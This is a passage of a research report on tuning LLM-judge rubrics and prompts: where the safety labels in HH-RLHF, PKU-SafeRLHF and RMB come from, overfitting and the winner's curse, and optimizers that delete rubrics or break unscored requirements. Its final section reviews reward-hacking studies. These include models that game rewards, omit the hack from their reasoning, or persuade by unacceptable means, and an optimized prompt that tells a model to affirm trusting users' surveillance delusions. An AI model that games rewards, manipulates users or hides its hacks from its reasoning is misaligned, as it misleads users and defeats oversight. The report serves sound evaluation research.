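The labels on which all these scores depend came from people, and in one case a model, with quite different instructions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. For the harmlessness data, the researchers asked crowdworkers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. At each turn, workers saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, so the "harmless" response in this dataset is just the one they didn't choose. The researchers did not define harm and let the workers interpret it as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

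When the Anthropic researchers labeled about 320 examples from a test set that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, though they suspected the sample was unusually poor. Still, Qwen with the seed rubric already matched 67.4 percent of the harmlessness labels. A search that raises this figure may fit the rubric to the workers' habits more than to anything the dataset's creators would endorse.

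The instructions for PKU-SafeRLHF are much more detailed. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), more than 28 annotators checked each response against 19 categories of harm, then compared responses separately for safety and helpfulness. They also considered labels and analyses suggested by GPT-4. The guidelines define "unsafe" to include physical, psychological, social, economic, political and emotional harm. One example of an unsafe response is a list of swear words given to someone who asked for some. A judge using the refined rubric for PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB would probably call that response safe, because it accurately answers a harmless question.

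The guidelines compare an explained refusal with a bare one, but as a question of helpfulness. A user asks how to hurt people with sulfuric acid. One response refuses, explains the danger and describes first aid, while the other only refuses. Under the guidelines, the first is more helpful because it contains more information. The safety guidelines treat safety as independent of informativeness and don't settle which of the two is safer. One of their examples favors a response that refuses to help with a beating and encourages the user to talk things over, but the alternative tells the user to bring an iron rod, so the example doesn't compare two refusals.

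The labels in RMB come from GPT-4 rather than from people. Zhou and colleagues had it read a description of harmlessness, list up to five features that a harmless response to the particular request should have, and score each response from 1 to 5 by how many of them it showed. According to the description, an assistant should politely refuse to aid a dangerous act or, better yet, recognize when its advice is sensitive and act with "appropriate modesty and care." The researchers wanted to avoid treating refusal as the only safe answer, and they say they made sure that when two responses are equally harmless, the one with more guidance scores higher.

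| Dataset | Who labeled | What they were told | Explained refusal against bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Provoke the assistant, then pick the more harmful response; no definition of harm | Left to each worker |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Trained annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4 | Judge risk using 19 categories and three levels of severity | Explained refusal is more helpful; safety guidelines don't settle it |
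| RMB | GPT-4 | Score against features it has listed for the request | Explained refusal scores higher |

The rule in RMB is close to the opposite of what the refined rubric told the judge to do, which probably accounts for much of the 27.9-point loss. It may also explain why RMB worked better as a benchmark. A rubric that marks down explanations would immediately lose agreement on RMB, so it could not pass during the search.

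RMB's labels come from GPT-4 and don't always match human judgments. Three human annotators compared a sample of the pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs 78.0 percent of the time on harmlessness. The annotators had seen lists of features written by language models, so their opinions were not fully independent. Qwen matched 82.6 percent of GPT-4's labels under the seed rubric and 85.0 percent under the tuned one. The human and Qwen figures come from different samples, but both Qwen figures are higher than the human one, so some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4 in particular rather than with people.

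### Drift, or a second group of labelers

Suppose a search on HH-RLHF produced a rubric that captured exactly what Anthropic's crowdworkers meant by harmful. It would still disagree with the PKU-SafeRLHF labels wherever the two groups of labelers disagreed. Lower agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF can therefore occur either because the rubric captures something irrelevant or because it accurately captures the first group's standard.

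The groups would not have to disagree much. Qwen's loss of 4.7 points is a net loss of 47 pairs out of 1,000. Reversing the label on a pair that only the seed rubric got right removes a match from the seed rubric and adds one to the tuned rubric, which narrows the gap by two. If the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had labeled the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and differed from the original annotators on 24 pairs of this sort, the loss would have disappeared. For the loss of 27.9 points on RMB, 140 such pairs would have been enough. Neither number is implausible, given how differently the three groups worked.

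*CourtGuard* (2026) provides direct evidence that PKU-SafeRLHF labels depend on the standard applied. It describes a system for judging responses under whatever safety policy a developer supplies, and reports that some of these labels flip under a different policy. Most of the flips involved borderline responses that neutrally stated facts relevant to some harm. The annotators had called these responses safe, but someone could still have used them to do harm, and both standards seem defensible.

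The seed rubric also had an advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, because Ding and colleagues based it partly on that dataset's own definition of safety. Tuning on HH-RLHF replaced some of that definition with whatever the crowdworkers rewarded, so one would expect agreement with PKU-SafeRLHF to fall even if nothing is wrong with the crowdworkers' standard. In the other experiment, the search tuned the rubric on PKU-SafeRLHF labels and its agreement with RMB held or rose, so those two sets of labels may have more in common.

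The loss can still be harmful even if it comes from a difference between labelers. If the company that uses the judge shares the view of the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators, a rubric tuned on HH-RLHF has drifted from what the company means by "safer", whether or not the crowdworkers would approve. If the company shares the crowdworkers' view, the same rubric may be an improvement. The agreement figures are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the intended meaning, and the seed rubric is the only record of that in this experiment.

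By that standard the two sabotaged rubrics have clearly drifted, because anyone can check their text against the seed's third criterion without using labels. The Overfit rubrics are harder to judge without their texts. For the one that lost agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF, the most useful evidence would be the target pairs on which its verdicts differ from the seed's. The people who wrote the seed rubric could read those pairs, without seeing the labels or knowing which rubric chose which response, and say which response they meant by "safer". If about a fifth of the verdicts changed, one person could read the roughly 200 pairs in a few days. Ding and colleagues do not describe such a check.

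## A judge tuned on 15 examples and tested on 54

Ding and colleagues had 1,000 labeled pairs for choosing among rubrics, but many teams have only a few dozen labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a case from commercial practice, in which a language model rated the quality of code directories from 1 to 5. The tuning loop was the usual one, although the model was not judging safety.

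One prompt matched 80 percent of the labels exactly on the 15 directories used for tuning, and 51.9 percent on all 54 directories in the benchmark. The second figure understates the drop because it includes the 15 tuning directories. If each directory counts once, the prompt matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, which leaves 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. (In another passage Wahi gives the number of tuning directories as ten, which would leave 20 of the other 44, or 45 percent.) A prompt that was fixed in advance and equally accurate on both groups would do this much better on the 15 by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

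The source of the labels changed, which could explain part of the drop in agreement alongside the obvious explanation, overfitting. Senior engineers scored only 15 directories, apparently the same 15 used for tuning. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. If the scores are whole numbers, an average error of 0.3 means that this model got at most 30 percent of them wrong. Suppose the judge would have matched the engineers on 80 percent of the other directories too. If the labeling model is right 70 percent of the time and the two models' errors are unrelated, the judge would match only 56 to 62 percent of the labels. The change of labeler could then explain 18 to 24 points of the 39-point drop. It could explain more if the labeling model, which was tuned on the same 15 directories, is less accurate on others,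 and less if the two models tend to make the same errors.

### Six rounds of changes

Wahi reports six versions of the judge's prompt, each scored on all 54 directories. The percentages convert to whole numbers of directories:

| Round | Change | Labels matched, out of 54 | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
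| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the prompt told the judge to look for, and none moved the result more than two directories from the baseline. Round 6 left the rubric unchanged and only had the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that scores first makes up reasons to justify the score.

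Round 6 gave the only clear gain, but the evidence for it is thin. It matched five more labels than round 5. Even if it corrected five directories and got no new ones wrong, coin flips would produce a change that lopsided 6 percent of the time. It matched three more labels than the baseline, and the same calculation gives 25 percent. Wahi ran each version once, on a single family of models, and warns against treating any result as statistically significant. Lee and colleagues got mixed results from using written reasoning on harmlessness.

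The failure of rounds 3 and 5 is just as hard to interpret. In one of Wahi's examples, a backend service kept allocating memory in a loop and never released it. The engineers gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, while the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. A rule that limits the score of such code brings the rubric closer to what the engineers mean by quality. But the rule should affect only directories with that fault, and the 54 tested may include very few of them. A search that keeps only the wording with the highest agreement would discard the rule.

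*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains how to put error bars on results this small. The usual standard error of an agreement rate p on n labels is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 12 matches out of 15, that gives 60 to 100.2 percent, but agreement can't exceed 100 percent. The paper recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which gives 55 to 93 percent for the 15 directories and 39 to 65 percent for all 54. These intervals are still too optimistic for a tuned prompt, because they assume nobody chose the prompt for its score on the same labels.

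### The optimizer that deleted the rubric

In an early prototype of the same loop, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge had nothing to grade against and returned prose without any scores, so the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for each missing score. The human scores were closer, on average, to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the placeholder prompt as the winner.

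The original judge therefore did slightly worse than giving every directory a 3. Either a chance-corrected measure like the one Shahidi and colleagues used or a count of the unreadable replies would have exposed the problem.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the error, but the paper also lists the incident among 13 changes that automatic checks blocked. Anyone who opened the winning prompt would have seen that the rubric was gone, but the loop could select a prompt without anyone reading it.

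In a second incident, Wahi's team tuned prompts for checking contracts against company rules, using human reviewers' decisions as labels. A bug in the software that imported those decisions marked some violations as acceptable. One such contract lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the omission, but this was scored as an error, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the prompt, and agreement with the labels improved. This would have been harder to spot than the first incident, because the remaining prompt presumably still read like a sensible set of rules with one topic missing.

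### How much selection alone inflates a score

A search can also raise the score without improving the criterion at all. Suppose a team tries M wordings that are all equally good, each with a true agreement of p. Luck will put some of them above p on the benchmark and some below, and the team keeps the one on top. If the wordings' errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by about

$$\kappa_M \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

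where n is the number of labels and κ_M is the average value of the largest of M draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four wordings and 2.04 for thirty. With thirty wordings and a true agreement of 70 percent, the winner's score is about 9 points too high on 100 labels (the top of the range that Databricks recommends) and 3 points too high on 1,000.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises whenever someone compares several prompts on the same labels and reports the best score, even if no model is trained.

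The same reasoning applies to Wahi's 15 directories. If every prompt truly matched 52 percent of the labels, the best of six would match at least 12 of the 15 in 14 percent of searches, and the best of thirty would do so in 54 percent. The six rounds on 54 directories averaged 46 percent agreement. If all six versions were equally good, the best would reach about 55 percent by luck, more than the 52 percent that round 6 reached.

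These figures are upper estimates because real wordings don't make independent errors. They share a judge and a set of labels, so nearly all of them will miss a case that is mislabeled or too hard for the model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no influence on which candidate wins. Only the candidate's own part inflates the winner's score. For equally good wordings, their model reduces to

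$$\kappa_M \sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

where f is the flip rate between two of the wordings, the share of cases on which their verdicts differ. Independent errors at 70 percent agreement would mean that any two wordings differ on 42 percent of cases, far more than one would expect from paraphrases. If they differ on 5 percent, the winner of thirty is about 3 points too high on 100 labels and 1 point on 1,000.

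Hu and Tang also measured the inflation directly. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and bank customers' messages, and for solving math problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. The researchers then scored the final instructions on 600 items not used in the search. The score from the search was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. These tasks have correct answers, so the scores don't depend on a labeler's preference.

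The loops that started with a good instruction are the most relevant to a team with a decent seed criterion. With 16 items, their apparent gains averaged 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages. On the 600 outside items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on questions and did not change on bank messages. GEPA's scores on 16 validation items also overstated its gain on bank messages, implying 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2.

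The remedy is to score the seed and the winner on labels that the search never used. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 such items removed the bias on average but left a typical error of about 6 points, as large as many of the gains people hope to detect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for searches that end with several finalists. They freeze the list of finalists and repeatedly split a separate pool of items in two, using one part to weight the finalists and the other to measure how well they do. With either method, 50 labels are too few to both tune a criterion and find out whether the tuning helped by a few points.

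### Tuned rubrics on later cases

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested tuned judges only on cases that came after the tuning. Their judge scored 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias. The judge received the human score after each turn, and a program retuned the prompt at up to six points. The researchers compared the results with those of a static prompt.

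The mix of cases stayed the same in the first experiment but changed abruptly after turn 214 in the second, although the human scores still came from the same dataset. The table gives results for one of three kinds of change, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. Each number is the percentage by which the retuned judge's average error was lower than the static judge's, so a negative number means the retuned judge's error was higher.

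| What the program retuned | Before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 55 | −78 | −106 | 36 |
| Instructions, with GEPA | 46 | −9 | −10 | 27 |
| Instructions with GEPA, then examples | 57 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Examples only | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

The tuned rubric was much better than the static prompt on new cases of the familiar kind, which is good evidence that it captured more than the quirks of individual labels. But when the mix of cases changed, its average error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 points, and then to 1.33. This was the worst result among three kinds of change. With one of the other two, the same method fell 12 percent behind the static prompt, and with the other it stayed ahead. All the figures are medians of only three runs.

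Kleinkop and colleagues consider the drop consistent with a rubric specialized to earlier cases, though they do not claim to have shown this. A likely mechanism resembles the accident with the 3s. If most cases so far have received similar scores, a rubric that tends to produce those scores has a low error until the mix of cases changes.

The way the program chose rubrics may also explain why the first retuning after the change did not help. In this version of the method, the program compared twelve new rubrics and the current one on just 16 cases from the batch used for the previous retuning. At turn 265 that batch contained only cases from before the change, so the program chose the winner by its score on old cases, even though the language model that wrote the new rubrics could see recent ones. By the last retuning, half of the batch came from after the change, and the rubric recovered.

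### A tuned question used as a reward

The most encouraging result for teams that want to train a model on a tuned judge's scores comes from image generation. Image models trained on a reward often produce duplicated limbs or warped objects because the usual rewards don't penalize these flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) started with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and tuned its wording on about 200 labeled images, using the method of Pryzant and colleagues.

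One tuned version focuses the judge on lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies. It also adds an exception: "Disregard any deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements." That is a reasonable reading of the original question, but the judge now has to infer what was intentional. It could treat an image of a person with a bear's head as deliberate, even though that is close to one of the faults the researchers wanted to catch.

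The tuned judge gave the better score to the image without artifacts in 161 of 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80 percent. The best of eight existing reward models reached 68 percent. Hong and colleagues do not describe keeping any pairs out of the tuning, so some of the lead may come from choosing the wording that scored best on these pairs. Choosing the best of thirty wordings with independent errors would add about six points on 202 pairs, only half of the 12-point lead.

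The researchers then added the judge's score to the rewards in five training setups, each with two sizes of image model. GPT-4o, which was not used in the tuning, rated the images as more realistic in all ten cases. Its ratings for beauty fell in seven of the ten, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. A short criterion tuned on a small set of labels can therefore improve a trained model by an independent measure. The experiment does not show how much the tuning contributed, because Hong and colleagues did not train a model with the original question as the reward.

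## A preregistered test of what prompt optimizers do to unscored requirements

A prompt usually states several requirements, but an optimizer raises one score. In principle, the search could weaken any requirement that the score does not measure, just as a search over safety criteria could drop an exception that no benchmark case involves. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this on question answering, using requirements that a program can check. They preregistered the study by fixing the hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests before the main runs, in a tagged version of their own code rather than an outside registry. Their results are the strongest evidence against a general claim that tuning weakens whatever the score does not measure.

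Most of the informative results come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The initial prompt instructed the model to respond with only a single JSON object, cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs, write "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs did not contain the answer, and keep the answer to 20 words or fewer. The optimizers could rewrite the whole prompt, but the only score they received was exact match, the share of answers that match the reference answer.

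Han and Kim compared GEPA and TextGrad, which revise a prompt in response to written criticism, with MIPROv2, which separates writing from testing. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version of MIPROv2. A language model first writes candidate instructions, guided by a summary of the training data, some worked examples and a random tip such as "be concise". A statistical model of the scores so far then predicts which candidates are worth testing next. According to the documentation of DSPy, the open-source toolkit that includes MIPROv2, each test normally uses a small batch of cases, and the program periodically runs the leading candidate on the full validation set. Han and Kim used MIPROv2 only to choose instructions, without adding examples to the prompt.

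Each optimizer ran three times on each of three datasets, once without any safeguard and once with one, for 54 runs in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts. For each requirement r, the researchers compared responses to the same test items under the initial and optimized prompts:

$$\mathrm{Net}(r) = \frac{\text{new violations of } r - \text{repaired violations of } r}{\text{number of test items}}$$

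They called this the net regression. A positive value means that the optimized prompt led to more violations.

### Answers that ended too early

All three optimizers did damage on HotpotQA, by the preregistered definitions. Exact match rose from 19 percent to between 41 and 54 percent, but net regression on citations was 10.7 points with TextGrad, 22.3 with GEPA and 41.6 with MIPROv2. The optimizers did no such damage on the other datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the optimized prompts reduced abstention violations by 2.0 to 5.7 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as word limits, had little room to improve and hardly changed.

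Violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, so Han and Kim looked for a common cause. The optimized prompts led Haiku to reason in writing before it produced the JSON object, and many responses reached the 200-token limit before the object appeared. Under a rule fixed in advance, a response without a readable object counted as violating every content requirement that applied to it. Such responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. All 1,629 unreadable responses in the question-answering experiments were 200 tokens long.

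When the researchers counted only items with a readable response under both prompts, net regression was within three points of zero on every content requirement. That comparison leaves out the questions that prompted the longest reasoning, which may also be the hardest. A rerun with a limit of 1,024 tokens avoids the problem, because all 4,500 responses were complete. The HotpotQA results, in percent or percentage points, were:

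| Measure | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net regression, citations | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | 200 | | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
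| | 1,024 | | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

With a higher token limit, the same prompts produced slightly better citations than the initial prompt, and MIPROv2 went from the least accurate optimizer to the most accurate. The rerun was not preregistered and the researchers ran no significance tests on it, but it changed only the token limit, so the original limit very probably caused the earlier, worse results.

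The remaining problem was that responses broke the format instruction. At 1,024 tokens, 26 to 62 percent of responses under the optimized prompts began with reasoning, although the prompt still asked for only JSON, compared with 2.7 percent under the initial prompt. The scoring program took the first JSON object it could find, so the metric did not penalize the extra text. Responses under the initial prompt also failed the strict format check 90 percent of the time, mostly because Haiku put code-block markers around the object. Those markers are easy to remove, whereas a long preamble costs money and can use up the space for the answer.

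Reading the prompts would probably not have revealed the problem. The key phrase of each requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 still showed a regression. The 63 cases cover four requirements in nine HotpotQA runs and three in nine SQuAD runs. The check only looked for the phrase, so it would have missed a new sentence that weakened or contradicted the requirement.

The study tested only one answering model, and each run tried only one to ten distinct prompts. Han and Kim estimate that they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. Other models may handle content requirements less well. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to a prompt by hand. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, then met the citation and content requirements on 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. The 30 cases are variations on a smaller set, so they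 are not independent, but a drop of 17 is too large to ignore.

### Two gates, and a rule with some tolerance

Han and Kim also tried two gates, which are rules that reject or penalize a prompt for breaking unscored requirements. To meet the preregistered standard, a gate had to cut new violations by at least half and lower the score on the target metric by no more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

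After the search, the selection gate retested the top three prompts from each run and accepted a prompt only if its net regression was zero or less on every requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates, which eliminated the entire gain in accuracy. These candidates were still subject to the 200-token limit, so rejecting them was reasonable. But the rule is too strict for small samples. In three runs, the initial prompt failed when the gate retested it against its own earlier results. Suppose a harmless rewrite changes compliance on four items for each of four requirements, and each change is equally likely to be a violation or a repair. If the requirements are independent, the rewrite would pass all four checks only 22 percent of the time.

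The other gate worked during the search. Any response that broke a requirement scored zero, and the optimizer received a description of the violation. At 200 tokens, the HotpotQA results without and with this gate were:

| Percent of responses | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 53.6 → 47.4 | 40.6 → 18.6 | 51.7 → 37.7 |
| Strictly valid format | 19.2 → 73.7 | 32.7 → 9.5 | 63.6 → 78.4 |
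| No readable answer | 27.5 → 19.0 | 47.0 → 0.6 | 13.9 → 10.1 |

MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs, and Han and Kim did not determine why. With GEPA and TextGrad, the gate improved the format but reduced accuracy, and the gated prompts made Haiku less likely to reason before answering. If that reasoning is what raised accuracy, which they did not test separately, the format instruction conflicted with the metric, and no gate could have preserved both. The prompt writer could probably resolve the conflict by adding a reasoning field to the JSON object.

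A more forgiving gate appears in a study of medical ethics. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, gave ten open models one of three constitutions or none, and had the other nine models score each response from 0 to 2 on autonomy, avoiding harm, benefit to the patient and justice. Their "do-no-harm" rule admits a constitution c for a model m only if

$$\mathrm{Score}_P(m, c) \ge \mathrm{Score}_P(m, \text{none}) - 0.1 \quad \text{for every principle } P$$

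It then picks the admissible constitution with the highest score on whatever the developer cares about most. Using no constitution is always admissible, so the developer always has at least one option.

Choosing separately for each model helped. A constitution based on World Health Organization guidance was the best choice for eight of the ten models on the study's clinical dilemmas, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's average score from 1.57 to 1.25. With the selection rule, the lowest average for any model was 1.67. Choosing by overall score alone, without the tolerance, would have given the same results, because the constitution with the best overall score for each model never lowered the score on any principle by more than about 0.04. Yang and colleagues also chose among four fixed options, which is much easier than controlling a search that keeps writing new ones.

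A tolerance of 0.1 on this scale is 5 percent of the range. If Han and Kim had allowed five points of net regression, their HotpotQA prompts would still have failed on average at 200 tokens, but they would have passed the content requirements at 1,024. New prompts should always be compared with the original prompt, as they are in both studies, because if each round of a search compared a new prompt with the previous winner, a loss just under the limit could recur every round.

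### Prompts that narrow the request

Some changes make requirements stricter but still leave them satisfied. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for such changes in the text of optimized prompts. Their optimizer, also called PrefPO, has a language model compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, then rewrites the prompt that lost. They compared it with TextGrad on 148 tasks with checkable instructions. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 attempts.

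TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, and PrefPO's averaged 4.7 times. For a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, TextGrad's prompt ran to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes and accented letters. PrefPO's prompt for the same task had 350 characters and passed just as reliably. On a different set of tasks, about a third of the content in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive. Those prompts could include worked examples, which may explain some of the repetition.

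Singhal and colleagues define "prompt hacking" as adding restrictions beyond the criteria to make passing easier. In one case, TextGrad changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A judge model flagged such restrictions in 86 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 percent of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8 percent of unoptimized prompts, including one that asked for a response in English, so the absolute rates are probably too high. No human checked the flags, and the study did not test GEPA or MIPROv2 for this behavior. When the researchers told PrefPO to make minimal changes, the flagged share fell to 31 percent, but the share of tasks where the prompt succeeded all 20 times also fell, from 82.4 to 75.7 percent.

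For a model that writes text, "exactly 65" is fairly harmless because 65 sentences satisfy the original request. The same edit would do more damage in a judge's criterion, because the judge would then fail a good response of 55 sentences. One of Ding and colleagues' refined rubrics similarly marks down refusals that include an explanation.

A limit on the size of an edit would not reliably catch this. The optimizer in *POaaS* (2026), built for small on-device models, accepts an edit only if its wording stays close to the original and its length stays under a cap, to avoid "intent drift". These checks would block a 4,002-character prompt for a short poem, but they could miss a change from "at least 50" to "exactly 65", which replaces only three words.

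### Several criteria in one judge prompt

A team could also turn the unscored requirements into scored ones. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tested this with a judge that rated news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. They extended TextGrad to all four criteria and varied which of its steps handled the criteria separately and which together. The seed prompt for each criterion said only "Rate from 1 to 5."

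With Qwen3 models, 6 of the 10 configurations never beat the seed wording. All six were among the eight that tuned several criteria in one prompt, while both configurations that tuned each criterion in its own prompt improved on the seed wording. One reason was that feedback became vaguer when a model had to suggest improvements for all four criteria at once. Another model rated how well the suggestions focused on a particular criterion, and the rating fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

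The tuned instructions also performed worse when combined. Darshan and Divekar put the best separately tuned instruction for each of the four criteria into one prompt, and the average correlation with human scores fell from 0.305 with separate prompts to 0.220, below the seed's 0.284. They suspect that the longest instructions drew attention away from the short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four.

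The problem largely disappeared with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4, all five configurations improved. After tuning, the prompts that covered all four criteria scored slightly higher than the separate ones, although they had improved less. The failure of six configurations is therefore weak evidence about the judges a company would use in late 2026.

Rewriting a prompt can blur the line between criteria. After a single step with Qwen3, the relevance instruction penalized "adding unsupported claims", which is closer to what consistency is supposed to measure. A summary with an invented detail could then lose points under both criteria, and someone who read only the relevance score might conclude that the summary covered the wrong topics.

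### Citations and the meaning of "safer"

In Han and Kim, every HotpotQA question used for tuning had an answer, so an optimizer could have deleted the instruction about unanswerable questions without lowering its score. On test questions with the evidence removed, Haiku abstained 89.3 percent of the time under the initial prompt and 88 to 90 percent under the optimized prompts at the larger token limit. This is the paper's most encouraging result for a safety criterion, because an exception in a safety policy that never comes up in the benchmark may survive tuning in the same way, at least when the search is short.

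The format instruction fared worse, apparently because breaking it helped the model answer correctly. Safety can also conflict with the score being optimized. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a search over skills, which are written procedures that an AI agent follows. The search used only harmless tasks and raised performance on them by 9.6 points on average. The agents also took more unsafe actions when given harmful requests, probably because better procedures help with harmful tasks too. In a safety criterion, the clauses most at risk are probably those that conflict with the labels, such as one that gives credit for explaining a refusal when the labelers preferred short refusals.

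The comparison has a more basic limit, because tuning a safety criterion changes the definition of "safer" itself. Han and Kim's code applied the same definition of a valid citation before and after tuning, and that rule was separate from the score. If the definition of "safer" moves from harmfulness toward disengagement, no program can count the resulting errors as it can count invalid citations. A gate could compare the new verdicts with those of the seed wording, but it would also reject corrections to a bad seed, so people would still have to judge the cases where the two wordings disagree.

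## Whether the tuned text shows what it has learned

People will compare verdicts case by case only if they suspect that something has changed. A tuned criterion has an advantage here over a reward model's parameters because anyone can read it. If the search has exploited a flaw in the labels, the exploit may be visible in the criterion's wording.

Optimizers exploit flawed objectives. Many of the examples that Krakovna and colleagues collected at DeepMind in 2020 involved simulated robots, but newer ones involve language models. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to game its reward within about 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning in every observed run, and it did so 79 percent of the time in the evaluation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs. Misaligned behavior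 increased substantially because the reward did not depend on whether the method of persuasion was acceptable. A wording search makes far fewer changes than this kind of training, so it probably exploits less, and it produces a text that people can read.

### Three rewards with a planted flaw

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how much such a text reveals. They used GEPA to rewrite a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

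| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint toward a wrong answer | Following the hint earns the reward |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with incorrect or speculative ideas, using notes that show how far each user trusts AI advice | Agreeing with trusting users earns the reward |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and then critique the result | A language model grades the chain after reading the critique, so mentioning a weak link can lower the score |

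They also trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning, and compared the two methods across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the text of each optimized prompt described the hack, and whether each trained model mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. In all three environments, prompts that caused frequent hacking described it in "a significant majority of cases", while models trained to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

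The comparison somewhat favors the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without planning it in writing. They note that hacks in coding tasks usually do show up in the reasoning. But other researchers have also found written reasoning unreliable. Siegel and Turpin, at the data company Scale AI, report that when models exploit a cue about which answer will earn the reward, their written reasoning often omits this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to hack while their reasoning was about properly solving the problem.

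The prompt from the sycophancy environment is easy to follow. The model should first scan the notes on the user. People who consult doctors or lawyers, or who cross-check facts, count as skeptics, and the model should treat their suspicions as delusions, stress reactions or cognitive errors. People who act on advice without review count as believers, and the model should treat their suspicions as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". In the prompt's sample replies, the model denies that a skeptic's tiles are tracking them and suggests a mental health professional, but it tells a believer that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and recommends signal-blocking pouches.

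A reader can see what is wrong with these instructions without running the model. In their reasoning, however, the models trained on the same reward very rarely mentioned a user's level of trust, and only sometimes wrote that they did not believe the user's theory.

The full prompt also has many rules about style, such as putting the first few words of most paragraphs in bold. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to delete instructions that do not contribute to the reward. For this prompt, it left little besides the two types of user and what to tell each of them.

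### Removing the hack from the text

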